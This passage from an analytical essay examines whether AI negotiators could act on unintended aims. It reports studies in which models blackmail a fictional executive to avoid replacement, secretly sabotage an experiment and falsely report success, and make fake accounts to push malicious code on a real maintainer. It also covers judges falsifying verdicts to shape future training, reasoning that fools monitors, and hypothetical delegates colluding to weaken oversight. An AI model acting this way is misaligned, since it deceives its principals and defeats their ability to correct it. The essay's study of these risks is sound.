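Ratification is therefore not a sufficient check on an AI delegate. Legislators, like ministers, would do better to approve the main priorities before the talks and require a named official to approve each important concession. The official could then explain the concession to the legislators, who could dismiss the official if the explanation was bad.

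Shareholders are in a weaker position than legislators. They don't normally vote on supply contracts, so they would see 2,000 slightly bad deals only as lower profit, which could have many other causes. They depend on directors and auditors to check a sample of the deals.

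## What if an AI negotiator pursues aims of its own?

An AI delegate can agree to a bad deal because someone tricked it or because an official entered the wrong numbers in its mandate. It could also do so because it was pursuing aims of its own. Four things have to happen for this kind of misalignment to harm a state or company, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Link in the chain | Evidence so far | What is missing |
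|---|---|---|
| An AI system has aims that nobody intended | Models have blackmailed people and sabotaged work in simulations | Any sign of a lasting political aim |
| It holds a role with influence | AI drafts bills, advises boards and closes supply contracts | A role in which it accepts treaty terms |
| It uses the role to change a rule or a deal in its favour | Models acting as judges gave false verdicts to protect behaviour they approved of | A case from a real negotiation |
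| People fail to notice, or can't undo it | Some models hid what they had done | A serious case that stayed hidden |

The last gap is less comforting than it looks, since nobody can list the cases that people missed.

How many places use the same model also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links has a one in ten chance of holding once the earlier ones do. Any single deployment then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and 100,000 deployments would produce about ten bad outcomes on average. If they ran on thousands of unrelated systems, the total would usually be close to ten. If they all ran on one model, either every copy would have the unintended aim or none would, so there would be a 90 percent chance of no bad outcomes and a 10 percent chance of about 100.

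### Blackmail, sabotage and persuasion

The best-known evidence for the first link is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive when they faced replacement. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that scenario, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not blackmail the executive at all. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

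Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one, a project lead at an AI company overruled an AI research agent's objection to a planned experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the agent, interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run it disabled the experiment, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked very precise questions. Ten of the other 11 models never sabotaged the work secretly, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed it without permission and then told the team.

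In another simulation, closer to politics, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It complained to its managers, who told it to drop the matter. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the software blocked the message. So it gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee, listed the ways a person could get it out, and helped her word a public question that would look innocent. It also warned her about the risks and told her she didn't have to act.

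Many readers will sympathise with the assistant, whose complaint was justified. But after losing the argument inside the organisation, it found an ally who could do what it was not allowed to do. Software that stops an AI delegate from signing a treaty would not stop it from trying to influence the official who can.

These cases are weak evidence of how often models behave like this. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and ran each model only 20 times. They do mention one case outside testing, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

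### Fake accounts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

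In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A maintainer refused. AISI (2026) found no resulting harm but still calls it a serious incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic called it "a serious failure of alignment".

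Apart from the malicious code, this was a small astroturfing campaign in which one actor posed as several people, though nobody had told the model to deceive anyone.

AISI's test conditions made this more likely. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. However, the model misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

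The model does not seem to have pursued an aim of its own. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, think it was most likely trying to complete its task, though they say motives are hard to analyse. The incident is therefore weak evidence that models have political aims of their own, but much better evidence that a model will manipulate people to achieve an aim it was given. An AI delegate instructed to win a fishing quota might invent public support for the quota, and its minister would be answerable for a campaign that nobody ordered.

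Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the model understood that its target was real. They replayed the incident in a simulation and rewrote the summary the model resumed from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would hurt someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

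In its answers, the model often insisted, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was fake. For example, it treated his use of AI coding tools as a sign that AISI had invented him, although many programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

People do this too, but it causes a special problem for anyone who supervises an AI delegate by reading its reasoning. If the delegate has convinced itself that a minister would approve, its reasoning will look innocent, with none of the incriminating statements it might have written while planning to deceive the minister. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason.

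### False reports

An AI system can change the rules without signing anything, by giving a false report to the people who write them. Lynch and colleagues tested for false reporting by having models judge transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no.

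When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview, acting as a judge, that a "no" would help train future models to stop refusing, it gave the wrong answer 86 percent of the time. When they told it that a "yes" would be used against future models instead, it was wrong only 17 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 percent to 3 percent between the same two conditions. The transcripts were the same, so the judges must have been responding to what they were told their verdicts would do.

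A stricter definition of following an instruction cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7 percent, mostly because the model then refused to give a verdict, which Anthropic's rules allow. But some Claude judges gave false verdicts even when they had a button for declining. Sonnet 4.6 did so 27 percent of the time.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the third link in the chain. A system in a minor official role lied about a fact to influence how later systems would behave. Many people would support its cause, but an arms inspector who falsifies reports for a good cause is still no use as an inspector, and might later falsify them for a worse one.

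### A deal between the delegates

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the American and Chinese governments let their most advanced AI systems negotiate a treaty, which a new system called Consensus-1 is supposed to enforce for both countries. But neither negotiating system shares its government's aims, and the actual agreement is between the two systems.

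The earlier tariff and quota example shows how this could get past a legislature. If State A gets the tariff cut and State B gets the quota, each gains 7 points. Suppose both delegates also want a clause that hands future disputes to AI systems like themselves, which lowers each state's gain by 1 point. Both states still gain 6, more than the 5 they would get from halving each issue. Both parliaments would ratify the treaty, and the clause would look like a technical detail. The delegates could take almost 7 points from each state before either parliament preferred no treaty.

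Human negotiators can do the same on a smaller scale. Helmut Schmidt used the Bonn summit to get a stimulus he had already privately wanted. Two delegates who share an aim that harms both their principals would be new.

Two copies of the same model might not need to discuss a clause that served their own aims. Either could guess that the other would favor it, propose it openly, and meet no objection. Many governments already rely on chatbots from the same few companies, so copies could easily end up on both sides of a negotiation.

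There is little direct evidence that AI agents collude. During AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made. Later agents found and used them. This shows that agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it, but these agents all had the same task, while delegates have opposing ones.

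When researchers have put copies of the same model on opposite sides, the copies have mostly behaved like opponents. They bluffed in Liang and Xu's supply-chain talks and misled each other in talks over groceries, and in the MIT competition one agent tricked others that ran on the same model. Being told to represent a side apparently affects the copies' behavior more than being the same model does. But in these experiments the copies had nothing to gain together at their principals' expense.

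Lynch and colleagues had an AI auditor question another model and then report whether it had obeyed its operator. When the auditor believed that an honest report would lead to retraining that removed the model's refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 as auditor reported falsely in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in none. In the false reports, the auditor shared the model's view about what was right and covered for it without any agreement between them.

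Researchers could test for such aims directly and at little expense. They could have two copies of one model repeatedly negotiate a treaty that may, but need not, include a clause weakening human oversight of AI, and count how often the clause appears. They would then repeat the talks with models from two different companies. If the clause appeared in 20 percent of treaties between copies and 10 percent of the others, about 200 negotiations of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference.

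### Learning values from laws that AI helped to write

Nay, who ran the early experiment on AI lobbying, worries about a problem that could arise even if no AI is scheming. In *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, Nay argues that anyone who wants AI to respect human values needs a record of those values, and he thinks law is the best one available. Polls cover only prominent issues and depend on how the questions are worded, while legislation is detailed, covers almost everything, and comes from a democratic process. If AI systems start to shape the law, later systems that look to it for human values will partly be learning from AI.

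A simple model shows how the effect depends on AI's share of influence. Suppose the public wants a law set at 0, and AI always advises setting it one point higher than its current level. If AI has a share *s* of the influence over each revision and the public has the rest, the law eventually settles *s*/(1 − *s*) points away from what the public wants. That distance is about 0.11 points if AI has a tenth of the influence, 1 point if it has half, and 9 points if it has nine-tenths. The feedback that Nay describes is close to harmless while people keep most of the influence, but becomes serious quite suddenly when they don't.

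Nay may be too generous to current law when he says that legislation largely reflects what citizens believe. Companies were lobbying for the laws they wanted long before chatbots, so AI would add to an existing distortion. Developers also have other ways to tell a model how to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, though Nay could reply that nobody voted for either document.

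### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives could reduce the public's share of influence. Companies and governments replace people with AI one task at a time because it is cheaper or better, and people lose influence over the economy and the state as a result. This could end in an existential catastrophe without any AI system pursuing one or any single advance causing it.

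Bargaining power depends partly on the other side's outside options. Suppose a union of customs officers can cost the government $100 million by going on strike. The government will give up a lot to avoid that. If AI can do nine-tenths of the officers' work, a strike costs about $10 million, and the officers will get much less in the next negotiation. They still have their votes and legal rights, but they have lost most of their bargaining power.

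Something similar could happen to public comments. A company uses AI to write its letters, so the agency uses AI to summarise them and then to draft its replies. Each step saves time. After a few years, a resident's letter may reach no human reader, even though nobody decided that this should happen.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until many people can't afford to live. It concludes that because no single system or event causes the harm, society has to manage much of the risk afterwards, through how it adopts AI and provides for the people affected.

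*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a fair point, because people who are losing their jobs and influence can be expected to vote, strike and demand regulation while they still have some power. The criticism is weaker against losses that nobody notices, such as the unread letter.

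Testing models for hidden aims would not reveal this problem. Every AI system in the story could be doing exactly what its principal asked.

### Do the tests predict real behaviour?

A sceptic can say that all the worrying behaviour comes from artificial situations. The researchers invented the executive, the whistleblower and the surveillance programme, and models may play along when they recognise that a situation is fictional. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model that often sabotaged work secretly, also said most often that it might be in a test. AISI itself says that tests for misalignment are "still nascent", because finding out what a model will do is much harder than finding out what it can do.

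This objection is reasonable for the blackmail and sabotage studies taken alone. It is weaker for the fake accounts because a real maintainer had to deal with them, although AISI had set up the task.

Artificial tests can also make a model look better than it is. In 100 simulated challenges modelled on the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Three Claude models released after it did so in 1 percent or less. The newer models may have improved greatly, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. They were far more likely to suspect one than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, which suggests that test awareness is a serious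 possibility here too.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of its own transcripts for signs of unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about break-ins during tests and training, which made up much of the collection. It provides little evidence about whether an AI delegate would slant a summary, because the company wasn't looking for that. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers undetected severe misalignment very unlikely, but lists among the limits of that judgment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

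If an AI delegate gets through 100 rehearsals of a negotiation without misbehaving, a ministry can be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 3 percent of the time, provided that the delegate acts the same way in the real talks. That condition fails if the delegate can tell rehearsals from real talks, and more rehearsals won't help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore argues for relying less on tests before release and more on introducing systems in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring them to be reauthorised periodically. A foreign ministry might, for example, have the delegate negotiate visa agreements for a year before giving it any talks about weapons.

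### Can rival AIs check each other?

State B's AI has good reason to expose a trick by State A's AI. Two systems with opposing principals may catch more tricks than any human official could, and they are less likely to share a blind spot if they come from different developers. In the experiment with judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a false verdict 1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 11 percent, under conditions where most Claude models did so more than 70 percent of the time. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about subjects Claude cares about, so other models might fail on other subjects, and Gemini, the most honest judge in this experiment, was the worst saboteur in the research simulation.

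The check depends on the two systems having different aims, as they do on the tariff and the quota. But two misaligned systems might both favor a clause that reduces human supervision of AI, and each would then gain more from keeping quiet than from reporting the other. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group as *AI 2027*, adds more rival companies and systems, and its misaligned AIs still find reasons to cooperate.

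An honest warning may not help either if nobody can verify it. When B's system reports that A's delegate has slipped something into the text, ministers have to decide whether the warning is genuine or a negotiating tactic. They need people who can read the clause and judge for themselves.

*Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI. Human auditors from each country would inspect chip factories and data centres in the other, and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. The aim is for each country to be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips are in places it can audit. The equipment would take a year or two to get ready. If AI systems designed it and interpreted its readings, the auditors would have to trust the systems they were meant to check.

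### Refusing and reversing

The simplest reply is that people can say no. The maintainer in July refused, despite the fake accounts. Parliaments can refuse to ratify a treaty, boards can dismiss an adviser, and agencies can reopen a rule. An AI system with aims of its own would have to get past all of these checks, and most political plans fail against fewer obstacles.

Refusal works when somebody notices the problem in time and understands it. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier behind them. Its own security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, because of unusual network traffic. An AI delegate that puts a harmful clause in a treaty produces no unusual traffic, only the treaty and probably a good summary of it.

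Harmful terms stay in place when removing them costs more than the person in charge is willing to pay. Suppose a clause loses a country $20 million a year, but removing it would require replacing the AI system that runs the customs service, for $150 million. Removing the clause would save $400 million over 20 years, but a minister who expects to be in office for four years sees only $80 million in savings, less than the cost of replacement, and keeps the clause. Replacement also becomes more expensive over time, because the officials who used to do the work retire and nobody trains their successors.

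Governments can make it easier to stop using AI negotiators by writing an expiry date into any treaty that gives AI systems a continuing role, so that the role ends unless they decide to renew it. They would also have to keep employing some people who can do the job without AI, even though this will look like a waste of money in years when nothing goes wrong.
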